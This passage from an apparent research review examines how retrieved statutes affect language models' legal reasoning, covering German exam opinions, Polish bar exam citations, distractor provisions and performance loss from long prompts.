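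| Gemma 4 31B | 33.95 | 33.64 | −0.31 | 36.30 | 35.19 | −1.11 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 28.52 | 29.51 | +0.99 | 31.60 | 30.62 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 31.48 | 32.59 | +1.11 | 31.05 | 33.09 | +2.04 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 29.26 | 28.46 | −0.80 | 32.35 | 30.49 | −1.86 |
| Magistral Small | 21.48 | 22.59 | +1.11 | 22.47 | 22.84 | +0.37 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 19.51 | 22.59 | +3.08 | 21.48 | 20.99 | −0.49 |
| Average | 29.89 | 30.60 | +0.70 | 31.15 | 30.91 | −0.24 |

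With hybrid search, four models improved and three got worse. Mistral Small 3.2 accounts for much of the average gain; the other six gained only 0.3 points on average. Its 3-point rise also mostly made up for an earlier loss, since it had scored 21.98 with no retrieved law. With named provisions, three models improved and four got worse. Only Qwen3.6 35B gained at least a point with both methods, and only GPT-oss-120b lost more than half a point with both.

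These differences are small, and each model wrote only one opinion per case in each condition. The study doesn't report margins of error for this comparison. The larger selection of provisions may modestly help or harm, but the results make a large average benefit unlikely for these models and search methods.

The extra forty provisions probably helped little because few of them were useful. Judging by the recall figures, hybrid search returned about two of the solution's provisions at k = 10 and between four and five at k = 50. The larger prompt therefore added two or three of the right provisions and about 37 that the solution never cited. With named provisions, the number of right ones rose from about five to between eight and nine. Retrieval precision fell from about 18% to 9% with hybrid search and from 50% to 17% with named provisions.

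With the extra law, the opinions cited slightly more of the solution's provisions. The share rose by about one percentage point on average with either method, or roughly half a provision per opinion, but scores barely improved. Citing the right provision earns few points if the opinion doesn't apply it, and the additional text may also have distracted the models from issues they would otherwise have handled well.

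### Gains and losses for individual models

The largest gain from any search method was 4.1 points, when DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 43.8 to 47.9 with fifty provisions found through naming, headnotes and hybrid search. That equaled its oracle score, even though the search had found only 24% of the solution's provisions. The same method gave Gemma 4 its lowest score with any retrieved law, 0.7 points below its closed-book result. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek would generally do as well with 24% recall as with the oracle's 91%, so luck may have contributed to its result.

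With hybrid search at k = 10, four of the seven models scored lower than with no search. Zubaer and colleagues point out that Mistral Small 3.2 lost 2.5 points and Magistral Small lost 1.9. Qwen3-Next also lost 2.1 points, and GPT-oss-120b lost 0.5. None of the eight methods produced a gain clearly larger than chance for Mistral Small 3.2, Magistral Small or Qwen3-Next.

Even the clear gains need some caution. The researchers count a difference as significant if it is more than twice its standard error, which is reasonable for a single comparison. But they compare search methods with closed-book scores 56 times and do not correct for the number of comparisons. Two or three differences would probably pass the test by chance even if retrieval had no effect.

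### The oracle's four points

The searches missed most of the relevant law, so their results may have been weak only because the models never received the provisions they needed. The oracle tested this by supplying 91.3% of the provisions cited in the solutions, about 47 per case, and leaving out only those missing from the collection. All seven models improved, by 2.2 to 5.9 points and by 4.0 on average, and the gain was significant for six of them.

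Providing the right law therefore helps, even for the two Mistral models that did worse with hybrid search. The best search method achieved about a third of the gain seen with the oracle, while hybrid search at k = 10 reduced performance.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports a similar gap between search and oracle. Across three models, three search methods raised scores for written legal reasoning by 0.1 to 0.4 points on the study's own scale, while supplying the right citations raised them by 0.6 to 1.3. Unlike in GPBam, scores improved for every combination of model and search method, although the searches performed poorly. The paper conjectures that any legal text in the prompt may lead a model to reason more like a lawyer. If so, legal text had less to add in GPBam, because its instructions tell the model in every condition that it is an expert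 in German public law.

With the oracle, the average score in GPBam was only 34.4 out of 100. No model cited half of the solution's provisions, though nearly all of them were in the prompt. DeepSeek cited the most, 41%, up from 26% closed-book, and Mistral Small 3.2 cited 19%. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the differences between them grew slightly. DeepSeek scored 47.9 with the oracle, 19 points below Gemini 3.7 Flash's closed-book score.

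Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in applying the law rather than obtaining statutes. The oracle results support this for statutes. But a German legal opinion also draws on doctrines that courts and scholars have developed, which the oracle did not supply, so missing knowledge may still explain some of the remaining shortfall.

### Ten provisions from the answer key

A follow-up experiment with three of the seven models tested most directly whether the core provisions matter more than the number of provisions. It kept only the ten most-cited of the solution's provisions and dropped the other 37 or so. The table shows each model's gain over its closed-book score, including with hybrid search, which supplied similar numbers of provisions but far fewer of the right ones.

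| Context | Provisions from the solution | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid search, k = 10 | about 2 | +1.29 | +1.05 | −0.49 |
| Hybrid search, k = 50 | about 4 | +1.04 | +0.74 | −1.29 |
| Ten most-cited | up to 10 | +2.84 | +5.31 | +5.43 |
| Full oracle | about 47 | +4.13 | +5.37 | +5.87 |

For these three models, the relevance of the provisions mattered far more than their number. Ten well-chosen provisions preserved 99% of the oracle's benefit for Gemma 4, 93% for GPT-oss-120b and 69% for DeepSeek. They improved all three models more than fifty provisions from hybrid search did, and 47 relevant provisions helped much more than fifty mostly irrelevant ones.

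This is impressive because the judges are instructed to require full coverage of the expert solution, which ought to favor supplying all the law it cites. DeepSeek scored 1.3 points lower without the additional provisions, so some of them may have helped it. It was the strongest of the three models and perhaps better able to use a longer list, but a difference of that size could also be chance.

The ten provisions may not be the "core" ones, because the researchers chose them by how often they were cited, and a provision can be cited many times without deciding anything. In the deposit case, a long opinion might cite the main rule in section 10 repeatedly and the definition of rent in section 2 only once, yet leaving out section 2 could change the result. The researchers also didn't test ten provisions drawn at random from the solution. If those had worked just as well, most of the benefit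 would come from the first few relevant provisions, whichever ones they are. A real system would also have to find the ten without the answer key used to select them, and the best method limited to ten found about five.

Two other variations kept all of the oracle's provisions. One added irrelevant provisions, and the other shuffled the original order, which put the most-cited provisions first. Gemma 4 kept a gain of 5.25 points in both, almost the same as before. GPT-oss-120b lost between 2.4 and 3.8 points in each, so padding lowered its score far more than dropping 37 relevant provisions had. DeepSeek lost 1.9 points in one and nothing in the other. Extra provisions can evidently lower scores, but how much depends on the model.

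### Names without wording

The oracle gives a model both the text of the provisions and a list of which ones the examiner considered relevant. The list could be a powerful hint. For example, a student who knew that the pigeon case involved a particular rule on council agendas would know to discuss the missing agenda item.

In the control, the models received the names of the right provisions without their text. All three stayed within 0.6 points of their closed-book scores, so the oracle's benefit depended on the models reading the law, not just knowing which provisions applied.

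The section numbers probably didn't help because a model can't make much use of them without recalling what the sections say. Zubaer and colleagues tested recall separately by naming a provision, asking for its exact text, and scoring the overlap with the official wording from 0 to 100. On provisions from the benchmark's solutions, Gemma 4 and GPT-oss-120b scored only 18 to 19. DeepSeek scored 51, but the section numbers didn't help it either, so poor recall may not be the whole explanation.

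The list may still have had value. The selection of provisions may direct the model to an issue, which their wording then enables it to resolve. Testing that would require giving a model the same provisions among many others, without any sign of which ones mattered. The padded oracle comes close, but the right provisions were still part of a deliberately assembled set.

### Why recitation does not explain the scores

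Across all 32 models, those that were better at reciting statutes also tended to write better closed-book opinions. The rank correlation was 0.92 for the 100 provisions cited most often in the benchmark's solutions, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both tasks. This correlation does not by itself show that models write poor opinions because they don't know the wording of the law.

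But models that have had more or better training tend to improve at many things at once, including reciting statutes and writing legal arguments. An index of general ability, not specific to German law, correlated with opinion scores at 0.85. Controlling for this index lowered the correlation between recitation and opinion scores to 0.75. That is still high, so recitation predicts some differences in opinion scores that the index does not. It may simply reflect how much German legal writing a model was trained on. Commentaries and published case solutions quote statutes and show how to apply them.

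The choice of provisions matters too. The 0.92 figure is for provisions taken from the solutions that the judges used for scoring. The figure was 0.81 for the 100 provisions that German courts cite most often.

Some models don't fit the pattern well. Mistral Large recited the benchmark's provisions better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (56 against 51) but scored six points lower on the opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored only 21 on recitation, about the same as Gemma 4, but wrote slightly better opinions.

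The oracle is better evidence about cause because it changes what a model has available. Closed-book, DeepSeek outscored Gemma 4 by 10.9 points. If this were mainly because DeepSeek knew the wording better, giving both models the text should have removed most of the difference, but the lead only fell to 9.6 points. This doesn't settle the matter, since knowing a statute well enough to plan an opinion around it may be more useful than finding it in a long prompt. But the wording alone can account for only a small part of the differences between models.

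### What the judges may have missed

These opinions have no human grades, but other studies have compared model judges with human ones. In Al Zubaer and colleagues' grading study, GPT-5 graded 16 answers to the pigeon case, a public-law exam, and scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the instructor. It had both a sample solution and a detailed grading scheme. On 71 answers to a criminal-law case, the best result was 0.60. Nagl and colleagues compared a different model judge with blind human reviews of 45 solutions and found a correlation of 0.76.

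Agreement at this level is enough to tell strong opinions from weak ones, but may not be enough to detect an improvement of one or two points. The GPBam judges received the expert solution but no grading scheme for the particular case. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal exams, finds that a grading scheme written for the task improves agreement between model judges and human graders more than anything else. Human grades would be noisy too. The review describes an experiment in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German exam scripts without such a scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale.

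Random errors should largely average out over 81 cases. A more serious concern is that the judges might consistently undervalue what retrieval contributes. They are instructed to ignore anything missing from the expert solution unless they are sure it is correct and relevant, so an opinion that used a retrieved provision to make a sound but unexpected argument might get no credit for it. Nagl notes that no study has yet tested automatic graders on such defensible alternatives.

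The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 grade 21 opinions that the panel had scored. Claude ranked them in much the same order, but its scores rose only about six points for every ten-point rise in the panel's. The disagreements came mainly from invented provisions and reversed results, which the panel seemed to penalize less than Claude did. If retrieval prevents some invented citations, the panel may have understated its benefit. Model judges also tend to favor long answers, and longer opinions in GPBam generally scored higher, though they may have been more complete. This could distort the comparisons if retrieval changed the opinions' length.

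None of these problems obviously explains why ten provisions from the answer key scored nearly as well as 47, since the same judges scored both. The choice of models is a greater limitation. The ten-provision test covered only three models, and two of them, Gemma 4 and GPT-oss-120b, had gained the most from the oracle. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash with retrieval. Both scored about 75 on reciting the benchmark's provisions, so supplying the text might add little. But they write much better opinions than the models tested with retrieval and might make better use of a large selection.

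## Polish bar entrance exams: wrong provisions worse than none

On the German exams, several models scored slightly lower with hybrid search than with no legal text, but most of those losses were small enough to be due to chance. Cengiz reported a clearer loss in August 2026. A model given the wrong Polish provisions named the right legal basis less often than it did with no provisions.

### Four controls on 300 questions

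The questions come from the 2024 and 2025 entrance exams for trainee advocates and legal counsel, 150 from each year. Each question names the act it concerns (e.g. "According to the Criminal Code") and offers three options. The Ministry of Justice publishes a key with the correct option and the supporting article. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had to choose an option and name its legal basis. It received at most ten articles from a collection of 82,508 articles in 1,133 acts.

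Citation accuracy is the share of questions for which the first article the model names matches the answer key. It ignores subdivisions of articles, but 69% of the articles in the key include one, so a practitioner would mark more strictly.

| Context | Correct citations | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 141 | 47.0% |
| Right article (oracle) | 211 | 70.3% |
| Articles drawn at random from the right act | 113 | 37.7% |
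| Articles drawn at random from any act | 76 | 25.3% |

Two of these conditions do not fully match their names. The oracle could supply the right article for only 264 questions, because 27 articles were missing from the collection and the software could not identify the article cited in the answer key for another nine. For 21 questions, the ten articles drawn from the right act happened to include the right article.

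Most of the articles from the right act, which Cengiz calls near-misses, probably aren't close to the correct one, since one article of a civil code may deal with leases and another with inheritance. In the deposit dispute, this control would mostly give the model sections on pets and subletting, and only occasionally one as easy to mistake for the right one as section 40 on commercial leases.

When given the same-act articles, the model cited the right article for 28 fewer of the 300 questions than it did closed-book, a loss of 9.3 points. It lost 46 correct citations, about a third of those it had got right from memory, and gained 18. If the articles had made no difference, these 64 changes should have split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

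### Displacement or copying

Cengiz attributes the loss to plausible but wrong provisions displacing correct parametric knowledge. The model has learned which article governs the question, but it outputs something else when given ten other articles.

Copying citations from the prompt can't fully explain the model's answers. In the same-act condition, the prompt included the right article for only 21 questions, but the model cited it for 113. At least 92 of those citations therefore came from memory, despite ten other articles in the prompt. All 76 correct citations in the random condition must also have come from memory, because none of those prompts contained the right article. In the oracle condition, the prompt contained the right article for 264 questions, yet the model failed to cite it for at least 53 of them, which is also evidence against pure copying. The automatic matching of citations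 to the key may have caused some of these failures.

A weaker version remains possible, in which the model sometimes takes its citation from the context just because it is there. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found a strong tendency like this in US case law. Six generative models read an excerpt from a court opinion and had to pick the holding of a case it cited from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". The models still picked one of the listed holdings in 38% to 86% of those items. But they could not name a holding outside the list, so the test shows that models often fail to reject all the listed holdings and provides little evidence about whether they forget what they had learned.

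This weaker copying is compatible with displacement, since displacement describes what the model lost and copying describes what it put in its place. But a model can also lose a correct citation by declining to give one. In *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), GPT-5 Mini answered questions on the US Code, company reports and patents. When search had failed to return all the needed passages, the model correctly answered only about half of the questions it had got right without retrieval. On Wikipedia questions, it correctly answered about a tenth. Cho and Lee attribute this to excessive abstention, in which the model declined to answer when the context was inadequate instead of drawing on its training. The Polish scoring counts a citation that the software can't read as wrong, so some of the 46 losses may be refusals. The Polish paper doesn't report what the model cited in those cases, but the outputs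 for each question are public, so readers could check.

The prompt's instructions probably matter a good deal too. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about news events, each with a passage supporting an invented answer. For events before its training cutoff, OpenAI's o4-mini adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time when the prompt let it weigh the passage against its own knowledge, and 87.0% of the time when the prompt told it to check the passage and then either answer from it or abstain. Most of the newly false answers replaced correct ones. A third prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave the model's own knowledge priority, restored at least 82% of the displaced correct answers in every model tested.

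This is better evidence of displacement than the Polish exam offers, because each passage supported one particular false answer and the researchers could count how often the model gave that answer. It also means that the 9.3-point loss is specific to the one prompt Cengiz used, as well as to one model. A different prompt might have produced a much larger loss or hardly any. The prompt that worked best for news is a doubtful remedy for law, though, because the model's own legal knowledge may be the part that is outdated.

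### Why random articles did more harm

Random articles from unrelated acts reduced citation accuracy more than wrong articles from the right act did. Accuracy fell to 25.3% with random articles, 21.7 points below closed-book and 12.3 points below the same-act condition. This is the opposite of what we would expect if wrong provisions mislead by resembling the right one.

Research on general question answering mostly finds the opposite. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages did not degrade answers, and irrelevant passages from a strong search engine caused more mistakes than those from a weak one. In *More Documents, Same Length* (2025), the larger models improved with more documents when the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, but not when they were paragraphs retrieved by a search.

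Part of the Polish gap is an artifact. The same-act articles produced 37 more correct citations than the random ones, but the 21 questions where the right article was accidentally included could account for up to 21 of these, leaving at least 16. Perhaps other articles from the right act provide cues about its numbering and organization, which would help the model recall the correct article. Their topic alone should add little, since every question already names the act.

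The difference in task may matter more. A random paragraph about a football club contains nothing that could pass for the answer to a question about chemistry. But a model that has to name a legal basis can cite any article it is given, relevant or not. Ten random articles therefore give it ten wrong citations to choose from, just as ten articles from the same act do, without any help to offset them. This doesn't explain the whole result, but it would explain why random distractors are harmless in one kind of test and harmful in another.

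Even an irrelevant passage seems able to displace what a model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models disregarded an answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. The paper gives the example of a model that knows who directed *The Dark Knight* but reads about medieval poetry before being asked.

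The Polish result shows that wrong provisions can do harm without being similar to the question. Neither control selected articles for that similarity, so neither tested the provisions most likely to fool a lawyer. Similar provisions might do more harm, especially to the answer itself.

### How often must the search succeed?

Retrieval is a gamble in which the model gains if the right article arrives and may lose if it doesn't. The four controls allow a rough estimate of the odds it needs. Let p be the probability that the right article arrives, and suppose that the model otherwise receives articles drawn from the right act. Retrieval then beats closed-book when

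p × 70.3 + (1 − p) × 37.7 > 47.0

which gives

p > (47.0 − 37.7) / (70.3 − 37.7) = 9.3 / 32.6, or about 29%.

If a failed search returns random articles instead, the threshold is (47.0 − 25.3) / (70.3 − 25.3), or about 48%.

Below the threshold, a system would cite more accurately from memory. At p = 20%, with other articles from the same act as the alternative, expected citation accuracy is 44.2%, nearly three points lower than without retrieval. At p = 60%, it is 57.3%.

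The calculation leans on several simplifications:

- A successful search is worth as much as the oracle, even though the right article usually arrives with up to nine wrong ones.
- A failed search does as much harm as a random draw, though real searches return articles chosen for their resemblance to the question.
- The model is equally likely to know the answer whether or not the search succeeds. In practice, a well-known article may be easier both to find and to remember.
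- All wrong citations cost the same, and every question turns on one article.

The 21 questions where the right article was present also raise the 37.7% figure. Adjusting for them increases the first threshold from 29% to about 34%.

The seventeen real retrieval methods Cengiz tested were all well above these thresholds. They put the right article in the top ten for between 67.0% and 83.7% of the 264 questions where that was possible. At those rates, the formula predicts citation accuracy of roughly 60% to 65%. The actual scores ran from 56.7% to 70.3%, all within six points of the predictions and all higher than the closed-book score.

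The formula underestimated the best method the most. That method missed the right article for 47 of the 264 questions but still matched the oracle's score of 70.3%. The wrong articles that a good search returns may be less harmful than random ones, perhaps because they refer to the right article or cover the same subject. Or the search may have failed on questions the model could answer from memory. Either way, the oracle score isn't a strict upper limit.

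*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which is to retrieve when the probability of finding the right passage, multiplied by the probability of answering correctly from it, exceeds the model's closed-book accuracy. The rule gives no credit for correct answers after a failed search, and this omission makes a large difference with the Polish figures. The threshold would be 47.0 / 70.3, or 67%, and the search with the lowest success rate would barely match closed-book accuracy. In fact, that search beat closed-book by 11.7 points.

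The 29% threshold can't be assumed to hold for other systems, because it depends on what the model already knows. A model that knows more has more correct answers that wrong provisions could spoil. In Cho and Lee's tests, retrieval raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the US Code from 26.1% to 45.8%, although the search found all the needed passages for only 34.8% of questions. On Wikipedia, where the model already got 73.7% right, retrieval added only 7.1 points, even though the search was far more successful.

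### The answers hardly suffered

In the closed-book test, the model answered 278 of the 300 questions correctly (92.7%) but named the right article for only 141. For at least 137 questions, it knew the answer or worked it out by elimination but couldn't name the right article. The damage Cengiz measured was to this weaker ability to identify the article. Answer accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 97.7% across the seventeen retrieval methods, at worst 3.4 points below the closed-book score.

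Scores this high could have fallen a long way, so the stability of the answers is informative. But it may not generalize, because the exam papers and keys are widely available online and the model may have seen them in training.

Wrong provisions also did little harm to answers in a test on Bangladeshi law, where the models were much further from a perfect score. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 multiple-choice questions and tested six small open models. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in all four orders of the options. One condition supplied five sections from the right act, including the governing one. Another replaced the governing section with a different section from the same act.

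| Model | No law | Governing section and four others | Five wrong sections, same act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7% | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.7% | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7% | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57.3% | 76.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0% | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.7% | 94.0% | 79.3% |

Four of the six models did better with five wrong sections than with none, and a fifth lost less than a point. Only the Llama 1B model, which couldn't use the right section either, lost more. Related sections may help to rule out options, or the extra text may make a model's choice steadier when the answer options are reordered. Removing the governing section lowered the other five models' scores by 8 to 15 points, so they were using the law's content, not just responding to its presence.

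Retrieved provisions can also lower a model's score, though. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. This exam also offers at most three options, but closed-book scores on past papers were only 66% to 78%, so a ceiling like the 92.7% isn't typical of Polish law exams. With ten provisions found by a basic search, GPT-4.1 rose from 77.9% to 80.7%, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 69.5% to between 67.5% and 68.7%. On the 2025 exam, with the answer options included in the search query, GPT-4.1 rose from 72% to 84% and Claude fell from 64% to 54%, although both received the same provisions.

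That looks like displacement changing the answers of one model but not the other. But the 2025 exam has only 50 questions, so Claude's fall is a net loss of five. Both models also had to reply within ten tokens, so a reply that opened with an explanation might have been cut off before it gave the answer letter. A more elaborate system that also searched court decisions and official commentary raised Claude to 85.1% on the past exams, which suggests that Claude could use legal text well enough when given the right provisions and sources.

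### Presence and rank

Much of the engineering in legal search goes into ranking the right provision first, but on the Polish exam this made no measurable difference to citations. Cengiz's most elaborate method searched summaries and sample questions that a language model had written for the articles, added an embedding search, and used a model to rerank the top forty results. It ranked the right article first far more often than simpler methods did.

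| Search method | Right article first | Right article in top ten | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate method with reranking | 72.3% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| Keyword and embedding search merged | 61.7% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| Keyword search | 61.7% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Three searches merged, favoring the act named in the question | 51.9% | 82.2% | 70.3% |

The elaborate method was right on 19 questions that keyword search got wrong, and wrong on 15 that keyword search got right. The corresponding counts were 15 and 16 against the merged keyword and embedding search, and 14 and 23 against the three merged searches. Chance could explain all three differences. The elaborate method took about eight seconds per question, while each of the others took less than one.

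Citation accuracy was much more closely related to whether the right article reached the model than to whether it ranked first. Across the seventeen methods, citation accuracy had a correlation of 0.78 with the share of questions for which the right article was in the top ten, and only 0.17 with the share for which it came first. The model receives all ten articles, so moving the right one from fifteenth place to fifth makes it available, while moving it from fifth to first only changes the order. Reranking is still useful for getting the right article into the top ten. When Cengiz removed it from the elaborate method, the share of right articles in the top ten fell from 83.7% to 68.6%, and citation accuracy fell from 67.3% to 56.7%.

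The evidence on rank is indirect, because nobody moved the same article up and down within an otherwise unchanged set of ten. On the German exams, shuffling the oracle's provisions lowered one model's score, but that list was much longer. Whether the right article is present doesn't fully explain citation accuracy either. Two of the Polish methods put the right article in the top ten equally often, for 73.5% of questions. The one that ranked it first more often (62.9% against 50.0%) had lower citation accuracy (57.0% against 65.0%). The other articles in the context are one possible reason.

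## Long prompts and padding: separating length from distraction

Raising k usually changes the number of documents, their order and the length of the prompt all at once. The Polish exam gave only indirect evidence on whether the order of the articles matters, but researchers have tested order directly with general questions. In other experiments, they have varied only the length of the prompt or only the number of documents.

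| Possible cause of a loss | What the experiment changes | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The amount of blank or hidden filler | All the meaningful text |
| Number of documents | How many documents share the space | Total length and the needed text |
| Position | Where the needed document stands | The set of documents |

### Length with nothing to distract

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question in short problems. The problems were sums of three variables from a list of fifty, school math, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programming tasks. "Perfect retrieval" in the title means that the model can copy the needed text from its prompt without error, not that a search engine found the right documents. The researchers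 tested this copying separately.

When essays padded the prompts to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as from short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and another small open model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums.

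Then they masked the filler. A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens to different degrees, and masking stops it from drawing on the filler at all. The model can use only the information and the question, as in the short prompt, but their position numbers are far apart.

| Task | Llama, short prompt | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, short prompt | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
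|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School math | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

This is good evidence that length alone can harm a small model. Much shorter prompts also reduced accuracy. Llama lost 11 points on multiple choice with only 3,750 masked tokens, fewer than the 6,000 tokens of law that the Polish system's prompts could hold. Distance between the information and the question wasn't the whole cause, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the two were side by side after a long run of blank spaces.

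The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85%, but that range doesn't describe the commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 on school math. Claude apparently lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, but its published results for sums and programming are identical, so at least one row is probably a mistake and relying on the Claude figures would be unwise.

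### More documents in the same space

*More Documents, Same Length* tests whether many short documents are harder for a model to handle than a few long ones. Each question requires facts from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, and distractor paragraphs on related topics bring the total to 10 or 20. The researchers removed distractors step by step, each time filling the gap with more text from the Wikipedia pages of the remaining paragraphs. This kept the prompt the same length and the needed facts in about the same place.

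Most models scored higher with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on one set of questions and by 10% to 20% on the other. Qwen2.5 was the exception, and its scores hardly changed. Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o all scored lower with more documents, and their larger versions generally dropped more than the smaller ones, so larger models do not simply avoid the problem.

The control is clever but imperfect. Removing every distractor document left only text from pages that held part of the answer, so the model no longer had to work out which pages mattered. Part of the gain may come from that. The equivalent for a legal system would be to replace section 40 on commercial leases with more of the chapter around section 10. The prompt would be no shorter, but the model would have one fewer candidate for the governing rule.

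Newer models still struggle when they have to process every item in a long list. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), every model did worse as the number of items grew, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items or more. More items also make the prompt longer, so this result alone can't show whether the number of items or the length of the prompt caused the decline. The task is also harder than picking out a few provisions and ignoring the rest, and is closer to surveying fifty states' laws than to answering a single client's question.

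### Where the needed text stands

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) is the best-known experiment on how the position of information in a prompt affects accuracy. As Lou and Shin (2026) summarize it in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long prompt and much worse when it was in the middle. Even models trained for long prompts showed this effect.

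For simple questions, the U-shaped effect of position has nearly disappeared in large 2026 models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 20 documents, placing the one with the answer at five points from first to last. On 500 English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Chance alone would produce some gap, so position may have had no real effect on the two large models. The gap can depend on the language, though. In Arabic, it was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 but only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. The paper also reports that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

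Working out what a passage does is harder than finding an answer in it, and may depend more on where the passage is in the prompt. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues tested ten models on long computer code. The strongest could copy code almost perfectly from anywhere in the prompt, but models were much worse at understanding what the code did when it was in the middle. Legal exceptions pose a similar problem, because a model that can quote section 11 must still recognize that it reduces the landlord's debt by $400. So if a model's accuracy on Wikipedia questions doesn't vary with the answer's position, that is only weak evidence that position won't matter in legal work.

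Other tests do not support a single rule for where to put the important text. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five points in the files that guide coding agents. It did not detect a U-shaped pattern, in which models follow rules at the start and end better than those in the middle, though the data could not rule out a small effect. *Lost at the End* (2026) cites work in which some model families did better with important text at the start and others with it at the end. Moving the core provisions to the start or end adds no text to the prompt, but developers would have to test which position suits their model.

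### Why more text might weaken the signal

A common explanation is that the model's attention is limited and has to spread over more text. In each step of its calculations, a model gives every visible token a weight, and the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose that one token from the definition of rent has a raw weight of 1,000 and every other token has a raw weight of 1. If there are n other tokens, the definition's share is

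1,000 / (1,000 + n)

The definition's share is 50% with 1,000 other tokens and 10% with 9,000. In the shorter prompt, adding a single token from a near-miss provision that looks just as relevant, with a raw weight of 1,000, lowers the definition's share from 50% to 33%. Another 1,000 neutral tokens would lower it by the same amount. This would explain why length does some harm and why near-miss provisions do more harm per token.

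The arithmetic is correct, but its link to wrong legal answers is a hypothesis. A real model makes many such calculations in parallel and can learn to give filler almost no weight. Spreading weight over more tokens also can't explain the losses with masked filler, because masked tokens get no weight. Du and colleagues instead suggest that models acquire a bias toward certain positions during training. Presumably, models see few training examples in which a question depends on something 30,000 tokens earlier, so they handle such distances badly.

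Training can shape position effects. In an experiment on Vicuna-7B, a small older model, *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) kept the training questions the same and changed only the order of the documents. When the most misleading distractors came first during training, the model learned to favor text near the end and did worse when the needed document came first. Search engines tend to return documents in this order, with the closest lookalikes at the top. Training a legal model on raw search results may therefore teach it a position bias.

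### How much newer models still lose

Models released in 2026 can read far longer prompts, but most still do worse as prompts grow. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The average model's overall score was 24.3% lower across the full range than across prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, the most robust model, dropped by only 8.5%. GPT-5.2's score for finding information in the prompt fell from 88 to 47, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 85 to 50. Some of the largest losses may have occurred because the software cut out the middle of prompts that exceeded a model's limit, possibly removing the text the model needed.

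The decline can begin well before a million tokens. Across 26 models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Many models also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents. A legal equivalent would be describing an exception that isn't in the statute.

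How much performance a model loses as prompts get longer depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while the ability to track a changing situation declined smoothly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows a similar contrast on GraphWalks, a test that fills the prompt with a network of linked points. According to Anthropic's system card, as reproduced on the website Agentpedia, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at 1 million tokens when finding the points that link directly to a given one. When following links outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell further on the step-by-step task, from 85.9 to 68.1.

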